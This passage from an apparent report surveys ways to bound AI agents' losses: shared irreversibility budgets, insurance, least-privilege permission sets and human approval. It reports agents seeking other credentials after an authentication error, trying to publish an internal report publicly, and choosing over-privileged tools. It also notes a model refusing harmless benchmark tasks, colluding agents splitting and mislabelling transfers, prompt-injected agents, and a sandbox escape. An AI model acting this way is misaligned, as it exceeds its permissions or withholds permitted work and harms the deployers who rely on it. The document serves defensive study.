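Finally, credentials must expire with their leases, and the issuer must be able to cancel them within a known time. The deployer also has to trust the issuer, the systems that enforce its decisions and the people who set the limits. Parkinson and colleagues suggest using formal verification, in which software checks a program against an exact specification, to look for any sequence of requests that would make the issuer break its rules. This could find errors in the issuer's code, but not a password left in a repository.

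## Budgets on irreversible losses across many agents

A budget on the authority that agents hold does little to limit damage that an agent can do in seconds. An organisation can also set a budget for the losses themselves. Whenever an agent takes an action that the organisation can't fully undo, software deducts the residual loss from an allowance that all the organisation's agents share.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

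Mohammadi and co-author Laurent Bindschaedler call this allowance an irreversibility budget. In their example, a company has fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000 at a limited rate. The company will accept at most $250,000 of risk across all the agents over a trading day. The agents normally buy at different times and stay well within the company's limit. Then an alert about a supplier's rising prices reaches all of them at once, and buying immediately makes sense for each one.

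If every agent placed one order of the maximum size, together they would commit the company to $2.5 million of purchases. This could happen without any agent being hostile or exceeding its own cap. The caps fail to enforce the company's limit on total purchases because they apply only to single orders.

A limit on the number of orders counts a cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract equally, even though they leave very different losses. The limit will therefore be too loose for contracts or too strict for drafts.

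### Charging an action before it happens

An enforcement point outside the model manages the budget. It keeps a ledger for each agent, for each workflow (a group of agents working on one job) and for the whole organisation. When an agent proposes an action, the enforcement point does the following:

1. It works out what type of action this is.
2. It looks up the charge, which is a cautious estimate of the residual loss.
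3. In each of the three ledgers, it adds the charge to the amounts already spent and reserved.
4. If any total would exceed that ledger's budget, it refuses the action or refers it to a person.
5. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three ledgers.
6. If the action goes ahead, it confirms the reservation as spent. If the agent cancels the action, or the organisation reverses it successfully, it returns the charge to the ledgers.

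Suppose an agent proposes a $20,000 order, of which $10,400 counts against the company's budget. The company's ledger already shows $200,000 spent and $45,000 reserved. The order would bring the total to $255,400, which is over the company's limit, so the enforcement point refuses it even if the agent has spent nothing that day.

Steps 3 to 5 have to happen as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two agents could both find the last $10,000 available and both spend it.

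The enforcement point, not the agent, decides what type of action the agent is taking. It identifies the type from the tool, the service contacted and the format of the request, then checks the type against the receipt afterwards. A compromised agent can still propose a final payment, but it can't label the payment refundable. If the enforcement point can't identify an action, it deducts from the budget the largest amount set for any type that might fit.

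When the budget runs low, Mohammadi suggests releasing old reservations that no one has confirmed. This could be dangerous for payments, because a payment that seems to have failed may still go through, as in Zhu and Wang's example.

A person can approve an action that would exceed the budget. The action then counts against a separate, audited allowance instead of the ordinary budget. That allowance needs its own limit, and a worst-case estimate should include it.

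The ledgers guarantee only that total charges stay within the budget. Even this requires the system to identify which agent is acting, keep every copy of the ledger consistent, avoid processing the same reservation twice and take its charges from a trusted source. Real losses can still exceed the budget if the charges are too low.

### Results when the charges are correct

Mohammadi simulated the purchasing company 300 times. Each run has 1,000 time steps, and during 50 of those steps the price alert makes every agent 100 times as likely to propose an order. Fifty agents make about 125 proposals on average during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the run. The charge for each order is 52% of its price, the value-at-risk figure from the earlier estimate.

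| Number of agents | Average loss with individual caps only | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 times the limit ($600,000) | 0.48 times ($120,000) |
| 200 | 9.7 times ($2.4 million) | About 0.48 times |
| 1,000 | 48 times ($12 million) | About 0.48 times |

Individual caps were enough for ten agents, but with fifty the company exceeded its limit in all 300 runs. With the shared budget, it never exceeded the limit, and the average loss stayed near 0.48 times the limit. This is because the company charges 52% of an order's price to the budget but loses 25% on average (0.25/0.52 ≈ 0.48).

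The budget let through all the ordinary orders that came before the alert but only 14% of those during it. Orders after the alert had to wait until the budget refilled.

Agents can get around individual caps by splitting a large transfer into small ones. In another test, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in amounts below the cap. With individual caps, all of it went through, and the company's total loss reached 3.9 times its limit. The shared budget let through $459,000 no matter how finely the agents split the money, because ten orders of $5,000 use as much of the budget as one of $50,000. Adding a cap of 5% of the budget for each agent reduced the amount to $200,000.

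These figures depend on the simulation's assumption that the company recovers an average of 75% of the stolen money. If it recovered nothing, it would lose the full $459,000, well over its $250,000 limit.

A circuit breaker, which stops all the agents once losses reach the limit, acts too late. Even with instant information about losses, the company's losses ended at 1.03 times the limit. When that information was delayed by 50 steps, the length of the alert, they ended at 2.2 times the limit, almost as bad as with no circuit breaker.

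In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They assume that an irreversible action takes effect instantly and that monitoring doesn't change how often agents attempt it, so better monitoring can't make such an action less likely. For example, if one happens on average every 100 days, there is a 63% chance of at least one within 100 days, however good the monitoring.

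That proof depends mostly on its assumptions, but they also suggest a remedy. If payments settle only after a delay longer than the monitor's reaction time, the monitor can stop a payment before it becomes final. The irreversibility budget instead avoids the problem by blocking an order before the agent places it.

### When the charges are wrong

Mohammadi also tested the effect of inaccurate charges. With every charge set at half its correct value, the company exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. The charge was then 26% of an order's price, barely above the average loss of 25%. When total charges reached the limit, losses therefore averaged about 96% of the limit, and losses only slightly above average were enough to exceed it.

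The ledger doesn't show this error, because the recorded total stays within the budget. Charges that are too high are easier to notice. At four times the correct charge, agents could complete only 5% of the work they proposed, measured by value, and people would soon complain.

Wrong labels did more damage. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million, and the company exceeded its limit in 77% of runs. Labeling actions outside the model is meant to prevent this, but it relies on accurate descriptions of every tool. A mistake in one description causes losses to be undercounted in the same way for every agent that uses the tool.

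Charges that are accurate in normal conditions can also be too low in a crisis. In another test, the event that made all the agents buy also reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25%, as might happen if a supplier ran into trouble. The average loss on each order rose to 75% of its price while the charge stayed at 52%, and the company exceeded its limit in 59% of runs.

The company could raise its charges when it noticed the change, but it would have to act very quickly. With a five-step delay in a 50-step alert, it still exceeded the limit in 39% of runs. A ten-step delay was no better than never raising the charges, because the agents had already used up the budget under the old charges.

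### One instruction, many agents

The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents do the same thing. To test this, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 records of agents at work in two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, the second of which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Mohammadi sorted actions with outside effects into broad types, such as paying, deleting and sending.

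In τ-bench, the type of action depended mainly on the task and much less on the agent. This is unsurprising, since agents asked to refund the same order should all issue a refund.

The AgentDojo records are more relevant to security. They include 35 planted instructions, each of which agents encountered in at least 20 runs while doing various tasks for their users. On average, agents then took the same type of outside action in 84% of the runs that shared an instruction, and the lowest share for any instruction was 48%. The agents couldn't communicate, so the content they had all read probably caused the similarity.

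The agents ran separately in a benchmark, not as a real company's fleet. The broad categories may also exaggerate the agreement, because an agent that sent a message for its own task could count as matching one that sent a message for the attacker. But even the lowest figure would be serious, because if 48% of fifty purchasing agents each placed a $50,000 order, the company would spend $1.2 million.

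The July 2026 incident at OpenAI shows a similar pattern among agents that could communicate. Of the 533 agents that had used the shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in the attack. In *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, Graber (2026) attributes this mainly to discoveries that all of them could see, with little role for imitation.

### Pricing and insuring individual actions

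Several other papers from 2026 price what agents do, but only one action or task at a time. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) is the closest to the irreversibility budget. In its design, software compares each proposed action with a safer default, such as saving an email as a draft, and estimates the extra loss the action could cause. If the agent's reserve can cover that amount, the software deducts it and issues a token for that exact action. Otherwise, the agent gets only the safer default, or a person decides.

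Chen's tests include a customer-service agent with a reserve of 500 units. A $500 refund requires 675 units, so the agent can't issue it. But coupons of up to $50 were free, and the agent could give away the same $500 as ten coupons. Chen fixed this by pricing the running total, E:

total charge = 1.5 × (E − 50), or zero if E is below 50

Ten coupons now require 675 units, the same as the refund. This change alone would still let the agent issue seven coupons before running out of units, since seven coupons ($350) require 450 units and an eighth would bring the total to 525. The software therefore calculates the units required for the whole set before allowing the first coupon.

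A companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), proves that this works in general. If the charge for each action is the increase in a running total, the charges add up to the final total minus the starting one, however an agent divides its actions. The proof covers only actions that count towards the same running total, so an agent could still gain by splitting a payment between sessions, companies or helper agents with separate totals. Mohammadi's shared ledgers close some of these gaps by counting all of an organisation's agents together.

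A reserve also blocks only actions whose potential losses exceed it. In a live test with three models and two database tasks, a reserve of 500 units prevented all losses in 30 trials. With 6,500 units, enough to cover the deletion of an important table, two of the models deleted the table every time and the third did so in two trials out of five. Deployers also can't take a reserve size that suits one kind of work and use it for another. To allow half of the agents' proposed authority, Chen needed 289 units for customer refunds and 6,457 for databases.

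*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets a premium for a whole task based on the customer, the assets at risk and the record of what the agent did. In a simulated portfolio, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569. But accurate premiums did not prevent losses. On 1,000 real coding tasks, the expected shortfall fell by 72% only when the same information also triggered reviews of risky actions. The method is for agents with a narrow role and many comparable past tasks, so it doesn't suit open-ended agents.

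*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for paying for agents' work and compensating the people who hire them. A third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. If the agent must handle the customer's money, an underwriter can promise to cover certain losses and require the agent's provider to put up collateral. The standard leaves it to others to estimate the losses and set the premiums.

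Insurance could reduce a deployer's residual loss, which is what remains after compensation. But an insurer may be unable to pay when many customers claim at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) says that a fault in one widely used model would affect every company using it at the same time. It cites a warning from the insurance broker Aon that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but can't easily price losses that hit many customers at once. Insurers can exclude such losses from their policies, but the deployer then bears them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) considers the danger of simultaneous losses low or manageable for now, partly because of these exclusions, but expects it to grow quickly.

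Charging higher premiums for extreme losses helps but doesn't guarantee that an insurer can pay. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, premiums covered the insurer's claims and costs 79.8% of the time with a heavy surcharge for the worst losses, compared with 4.5% without the surcharge. A deployer should therefore reduce a charge against the loss budget only by the amount that an insurer would certainly pay in a widespread failure.

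### Why more agents do not average out the risk

Insurers normally rely on losses averaging out across many customers. This doesn't work when one event affects everyone. Nagaraj and Lee give a formula for the expected shortfall per agent in a very large fleet:

expected shortfall = M × p/(1 − τ) + μ

M is the loss a shared shock causes each agent, p is the probability of the shock, μ is the average ordinary loss, and τ is the confidence level. The formula applies when p is at most 1 − τ.

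Suppose a shock that hits every agent at once has a 2% chance of happening and would cost $50,000 per agent, while ordinary losses average $1,000 per agent. The average loss is $2,000 per agent, but the expected shortfall at the 95% confidence level is 50,000 × 0.02/0.05 + 1,000 = $21,000 per agent, however many agents the company adds. If shocks hit agents independently, the expected shortfall per agent would fall towards $2,000 as the fleet grew.

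If an adversary can cause the shock whenever it likes, the 2% chance no longer applies. The planner has to assume that the shock will happen and that the loss will average $51,000 per agent, or $2.55 million for a fleet of fifty.

Nagaraj and Lee find two ways to reduce the shared part of the loss from irreversible actions: prevent the action, or expose fewer agents to the same shock. The effects multiply, so blocking half of the harmful actions and exposing half as many agents leaves a quarter of the shared loss. Dividing agents into isolated groups can also contain a compromise that spreads from one agent to another. If each compromised agent would on average compromise two more, a large outbreak could reach about 80% of the fleet. Four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 20%, but an attacker who could start an outbreak in every group would still reach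 about 80% of the fleet.

Using different models may not keep agents' losses independent. Nagaraj and Lee show that if agents defer to one another more in a crisis, their losses can rise together even when they share no model or tools. Nobody has yet tested whether agents do defer more in a crisis.

### What a worst-case planner should charge

The 52% charge in the purchasing example is too low for an untrusted agent. It allows about $481,000 of orders before the ledger is full, nearly twice the company's limit, and the company could lose all of it. Charging the full price would hold the loss to $250,000 however correlated the failures are, because the full prices add up to the loss if every order fails.

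With this approach, the company could place only about half as many orders by value. Mohammadi found that charging by type of action let agents complete 1.8 times as much work by value as a cap on full prices. A planner can recover some of the lost capacity by giving credit for money an adversary can't reach. If an escrow service holds $30,000 of a $50,000 payment until an independent check confirms delivery, the planner needs to charge only $20,000 to the budget.

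Simple addition fails when actions are dangerous together. The running-total method can be extended to cover them by charging for the increase in the worst total loss:

charge for an action = worst total loss with the action − worst total loss without it

With the earlier invented figures, deleting a company's backups adds $10,000 to the worst total loss. Deleting the database afterwards raises it to $6 million, so the second deletion has a charge of $5.99 million and the enforcement point refuses it. In the other order, deleting the database would have a charge of $50,000 and deleting the backups $5.95 million. It doesn't matter which agent takes which action, as long as the agents share a ledger and the planner has identified the combination.

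The planner should set charges for crisis conditions from the start. An adversary can wait for a crisis or cause one, and the five-step delay in the simulation shows that there would be little time to adjust.

An adversary can also exploit the budget's reset time. If the budget resets at midnight, agents could spend $250,000 just before and another $250,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period would prevent this, but would still allow $5 million over 20 trading days. In the simulation, an attack spread over three budget periods moved 72% of what it attempted to move. The company therefore also needs a monthly or yearly limit based on what it could afford to lose in that time. Mohammadi found such limits hard to set, because a single long-term ledger either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

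## Trading usefulness against worst-case loss

A company that counts the full price of every purchase against a loss budget can place only about half as many orders. Most limits on an agent's permissions also prevent some useful work, so a deployer has to decide how much usefulness to give up for how much protection. Researchers have begun to measure how much usefulness is lost, though mostly in small or artificial tests. They disagree about whether the worst case should set the limit.

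### The constrained choice

Let U(S) be the value of the work an agent can do with a set of permissions S, and let T be the deployer's tolerance, the largest loss they are willing to risk. The problem is to

choose S to maximise U(S), subject to L(S) ≤ T.

U(S) measures usefulness if the agent does its job, and L(S) measures the loss if it does the most harmful thing it can. The deployer plans for both cases because they can't tell in advance which kind of agent they have.

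Take three permissions for the coding assistant, with new invented figures. Losses are in thousands of dollars, and the tolerance is 50.

| Permission | Usefulness | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Read private code | 6 | 5 |
| Write publicly | 5 | 20 |
| Read public issues | 4 | 0 |

An agent that can both read private code and write publicly could publish the code, which would cost 400. The main options for a single agent are therefore:

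| Permissions held | Usefulness | Worst-case loss | Within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public writing and public issues | 9 | 20 | Yes |
| Private code and public issues | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| Private code and public writing | 11 | 400 | No |
| All three | 15 | 400 | No |

The best a single agent can do is 10.

Two isolated agents can do better. One reads private code and public issues, and the other writes publicly. Even if both misbehave, the loss is 5 + 20 = 25. Together they hold all the permissions, which are worth 15 points of usefulness, but they can't do tasks that combine private reading with public writing, such as moving a function from a private repository to a public one. If those tasks account for 3 of the 5 points for public writing, the two agents provide 12 points. The agents must stay isolated to keep the possible loss at 25, because a shared folder would raise it back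 to 400.

The best choice changes with the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Best arrangement | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | One agent that reads public issues | 4 |
| 5 to just under 25 | One agent that reads private code and public issues | 10 |
| 25 to just under 400 | Two isolated agents | 12 |
| 400 or more | One agent with all three permissions | 15 |

Doubling the tolerance from 50 to 100 gains nothing here, and multiplying it by eight gains 3 points. By drawing up such a table first, a deployer can see whether the exact tolerance is worth debating.

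Real cases are much larger. The assistant has about 40 tools, which can form about a trillion sets, although a program can skip any set that contains a smaller set already over the tolerance.

### The smallest set that does the job

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) solves the related problem of finding the smallest set of permissions an agent needs to carry out a given plan. Services such as Gmail already group their operations into scopes, bundles of access that a user can grant to another program. MiniScope treats a scope that allows more operations as broader and more sensitive. It chooses among the scopes by integer programming, a mathematical method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no decisions.

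Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on invented requests for ten real applications, including Slack and Dropbox. It added 1% to 6% to the time an agent took. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, proprietary models reached 70% to 83% optimality and open-source models 20% to 34%. They also used MiniScope to find six real connectors that had more access than they needed.

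MiniScope has no loss limit, so the worst-case loss of the smallest sufficient set may still exceed T. There may also be more than one such set. For example, an agent might find a meeting time in either the user's calendar or email, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses a cost model to settle any remaining choice, without discussing whether the best answer is unique. Comparing L(S) for the calendar and email sets would settle the choice, probably in favour of the calendar.

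### What limits cost in tests

To measure how much the rules in *Bounded Agents* reduce task completion, Muruaga ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 pairings of a user's task with a planted attack from AgentDojo. The model completed about 84% of the users' tasks without the rules. Completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in a strict setting, where the enforcement point refused every action that needed a person's approval, and by 8.6 points in an interactive setting, where a simulated person approved any action that lacked only approval.

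| Simulated workplace | No rules | Strict | With simulated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Bank | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel service | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Approval recovered all the points lost in the travel service, but only 3.5 of the 16.5 lost in Slack. Other rules must have caused most of the failures there, so more approvals would not have helped.

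Muruaga also compared the rules with Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed policies, written by hand for this test. Both systems stopped every attack. The model completed 59.7% of the bank tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks with Progent, against 58.8% and 86.7% with Muruaga's rules and simulated approval. Progent's weighted average lead of 1.6 points was within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set in advance for calling the systems equivalent. The comparison is fairer than most because both systems used the same model and tasks, but Muruaga created one of them and ran Progent only twice on each suite.

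Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a design that divides the handling of each action among a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, and uses an operating-system sandbox to limit what the executor can change. With all these controls active, the attack success rate was 7.7%, down from 98.3% with no protection. The system also refused six of 54 harmless operations, or 11.1%, though the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.2% to 22.2%.

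The sandbox caused all six refusals of harmless operations. The gate allowed work in both the project folder and a temporary area, while the sandbox allowed changes only in the session's working folder. Without the sandbox, the system refused no harmless operations, but 30.8% of attacks succeeded. The sandbox therefore stopped a further 23 in every hundred attacks, but it also refused about 11 in every hundred harmless operations. Widening the sandbox to match the gate's folders might prevent some of these refusals, but it could also let more attacks succeed.

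Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, report a case with no loss of usefulness. Their software hides a dangerous tool from the agent until the task needs it and a trusted step has authorised it. For instance, the agent can't see the tool for sending email until something other than the email's text has confirmed the recipient. The agent completed all 182 test tasks at the default setting and 89% at a weaker setting.

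The weaker setting failed because it was too tolerant of risk when it planned a route. The software scores each route as

number of steps + λ × total risk,

where a high-risk tool has a risk of 4 and λ is a weight that the deployer chooses. With λ = 0.5, a route consisting of one dangerous step scores 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so it beats a safe route of four steps. The software would choose the shortcut, then refuse to show the tool because nobody had authorised it, and the task would fail. With λ = 2, the shortcut scores 9 and the safe route wins.

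The perfect score is weak evidence of performance in ordinary work. Iyer and Babu used a scripted agent and simulated tools, and every method they compared completed every task at its normal setting, even the method that showed the agent all 100 tools. Their description of each tool's effects and risks was also complete, which is hard to achieve in a real company. In a further test with seven language models on 80 of the tasks, their method used about 17% more text than a similar filter that ignored risk.

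The largest loss of usefulness comes from CaMeL, the design in which one model plans the tool calls and another reads outside text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it in October 2026 on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent shares among four specialists. Giving every agent CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

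A CaMeL agent has to write a program for handling a tool's output before it has seen any of that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of what each tool returns before the agents could do reasonably well. Stronger models seem to cope better with planning in advance, so the loss of usefulness may shrink as models improve. These figures cover only the separation of planning from reading, because the team set no policies on where data could go. Such policies could block more work.

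In the same tests, protecting each agent with CaMeL was not enough, because one agent could pass an attacker's text to another as if it were an instruction. A version that sends instructions and data through separate channels stopped the remaining attacks, but it reduced usefulness by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

### Why the figures are not comparable

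It would be a mistake to rank these designs by their cost, because the tests count different things:

| Test | Ordinary work | What counts as a cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Agents* | AgentDojo tasks with an attack present | Unfinished tasks | 8.6 or 13.9 points |
| Jing | 54 single operations | Refused operations | 11.1% |
| Iyer and Babu | 182 synthetic tasks with a scripted agent | Unfinished tasks | 0 or 11 points |
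| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 112 professional tasks with no attack | Unfinished tasks, as judged by a model | 21.6 points |

A refusal rate for single operations can't be compared directly with a failure rate for whole tasks. If a task needed ten operations and each had an independent 11.1% chance of refusal, the agent would complete the task without a refusal only 31% of the time. Real refusals cluster around particular folders, so some tasks could run into refusals much less often than this, while others could run into one every time.

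Muruaga reports results with and without a simulated approver, whereas Jing counts a request for approval as if the action had gone ahead. Jing's figure therefore leaves out the time people would spend answering requests.

A model's refusals can also affect the figures. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks with no attack present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it recognised a security benchmark and became cautious, so they report its results with and without those refusals.

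*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed criteria for evaluating least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing identity systems and the quality of audit records, as well as how many attacks a method stops. For the constrained choice, a study would also need to hold the tolerance fixed, for example by giving each design the same tasks, model and cap on L(S), then reporting how much work got done. None of these studies makes that comparison.

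### Buying back usefulness with human approval

Human approval seems an easy way to relax a limit. In the invented example, one agent could hold all three permissions if a person checked every public post. If that person always recognised private code, usefulness would be 15 and there would be no loss from publishing the code.

The evidence on reviewers is discouraging. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't show that users are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands that deserve approval.

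Anthropic tested carelessness more directly. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers also became less attentive as sessions went on, with about 17% catching the command early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users, and they may have trusted the test environment to be harmless. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace most prompts with an automatic check. But even if real users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

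The automatic check is a second model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks those that look dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to just 943, or 89.6%.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it.

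Neither the user nor the automatic check lowers L(S) much as a reviewer. If each attempt has an independent 11% chance of passing the automatic check, there is a 30% chance that at least one of three attempts passes. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who is the weaker reviewer. An adversary's attempts would not be independent, since it would choose the commands most likely to pass. A deployer can use these detection rates to estimate expected loss, but should calculate the worst case as if the reviewer had approved the action.

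Approval is more useful when people make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality, not its safety, but they show that users read plans. MiniScope prompts users about groups of operations instead of single calls. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that it prompted for confirmation at a rate of 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. At the upper end of that range, users could easily fall into the same habit of clicking "approve".

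### Agents that choose more power than they need

A deployer who grants wide permissions may not be able to rely on the agent to use them sparingly. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that six of 11 agents often chose needlessly powerful tools. They wrote 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three of the tools had modest permissions and three had much greater ones, such as direct access to a whole database.

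The modest tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The agent had five turns, and Yang and colleagues recorded a failure if it used a powerful tool before trying every modest one. Six agents failed in more than 30% of scenarios. The failure rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

Errors caused much of the problem. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, after trying one modest tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. An agent that behaves well when everything works may therefore choose more powerful tools during an outage.

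In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of the visible prices in elastic least privilege, with fixed labels and no budget. They labelled each tool with a note such as "administer, cost 9/10" and ran eight models through the same scenarios. The notes reduced the choice of needlessly powerful tools by up to 19.3 points. Notes in the same format about response times had no such effect, so the models were reacting to the privilege information.

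The labels mainly led most models to put off choosing a powerful tool until the modest ones had failed. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege worked better. It increased the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool on seven of the eight models, with the largest increase from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even in that best case, nearly half of the tasks were not completed this way. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels alongside enforcement, not in place of it.

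The remedy is simpler for an untrusted agent, because a powerful tool counts towards L(S) whether or not the agent tends to choose it. In these scenarios a deployer could remove all three powerful tools and lose no usefulness, because each modest tool works when the agent tries it again. Real tools are harder to sort by privilege. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that the scenarios' human reviewers discarded any case in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous.

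### The case against worst-case limits

Critics of worst-case limits can argue that they often block useful work, because some jobs need a permission whose worst-case loss exceeds any sensible tolerance. In the earlier figures, writing code in repository A could cost $400,000, so a $10,000 cap would prevent the assistant from repairing the build, however unlikely the loss.

Strict limits can also fail because people remove them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off. The users in those sessions are more exposed than they would have been under a looser rule they were willing to keep.

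Narrow access can cause errors of its own, because an agent that is blocked may try something more dangerous. Anthropic describes an agent that met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before Anthropic's automatic check stopped it.

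These cases are good arguments against narrowing one permission while leaving a wider route open, but weaker arguments against a limit on L(S), which should already account for the stray credentials and the public site. A deployer can also often reduce L(S) without withholding the permission a job needs, for example by having a person approve each build repair before anyone installs it.

The alternative to a worst-case limit is to maximise expected value. To compare the two approaches, suppose each point of usefulness in the invented example is worth $1,000 a month, and let p be the monthly chance that an adversary takes control and causes the largest possible loss. In thousands of dollars, the monthly values are

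one agent with all three permissions: 15 − 400p

two isolated agents: 12 − 25p.

The single agent and the pair have equal expected value when p = 3/375, or 0.8%. If p is 0.2%, the single agent is worth 14.2 and the pair 11.95. If p is 2%, the single agent is worth 7 and the pair 11.5. A planner who goes by expected value therefore has to know whether p is above or below 0.8%.

Nobody can estimate p that well. *Bounded Agents* cites one competition in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 leading models, and a benchmark in which they ranged from 13% to 43% across six models. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues without CaMeL, the rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, and they warn that the zero may not hold against attackers who adapt. These are rates per attack, so to calculate p, a deployer would also need to know how often someone will attack, and attackers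 are likelier to try when an agent has valuable access.

Worst-case planning still requires some judgements about probability, because someone has to decide which events are possible, including whether a safeguard can fail. When Jing ran 66 attacks against the real sandbox, five took effect, and one of those escaped the boundary. A planner who calculates L(S) as if the sandbox always holds in effect gives that escape a probability of zero. If they instead assume that every safeguard can fail at once, L(S) becomes so large that no agent is acceptable.

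A cap on L(S) suits losses that the organisation could not survive or repair, because a mistaken estimate of p would be ruinous there. Expected value is the better guide for choosing among the arrangements that stay under the cap, where an error in p leads to at most a tolerable loss. The planner should still check whether the cap holds when some safeguards fail, starting with any single failure that would push the loss above it.

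### Current practice and guidance

Companies already make this choice differently for different agents. Anthropic's security team used worst-case reasoning for the company's internal incident-response agent.

Anthropic's approach to its coding product is closer to weighing expected value. In August 2026, it made the automatic check the default on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. It argues that the check is better than the average user at preventing harm and lets agents work for longer. Business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that adopted it may have been more productive anyway. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

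OpenAI's guidance for enterprises focuses more on what an agent's permissions allow when combined, as in its example of an invoice agent that renews a contract. It relies on human approval for some outward actions, so its protection is limited by how carefully people review those actions.

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) concentrates on identity. It warns that an agent without a managed identity and role-based limits may read or change sensitive data in ways nobody intended, and that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their access systems. Giving each agent its own identity and a specific scope makes L(S) easier to calculate and lets a company withdraw one agent's access without disrupting the others, but the company must still decide how large a loss to accept.

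Refusing access is the strictest option, and JPMorgan took it with outside agents in October 2026. Refusal removes the risk of granting access but also gives up any benefit the agents would have provided. That can be reasonable for a bank, where the largest loss from a single agent may be enormous and hard to estimate.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are also cautious and would restrict agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which amounts to a small T. In the invented example, a tolerance below 5 would limit the coding assistant to reading public issues, for a usefulness of 4 out of 15. An organisation that follows this advice can still make its agents a good deal more useful by splitting work between isolated agents and replacing broad tokens with narrow ones, because both changes fit more tasks within the same tolerance.
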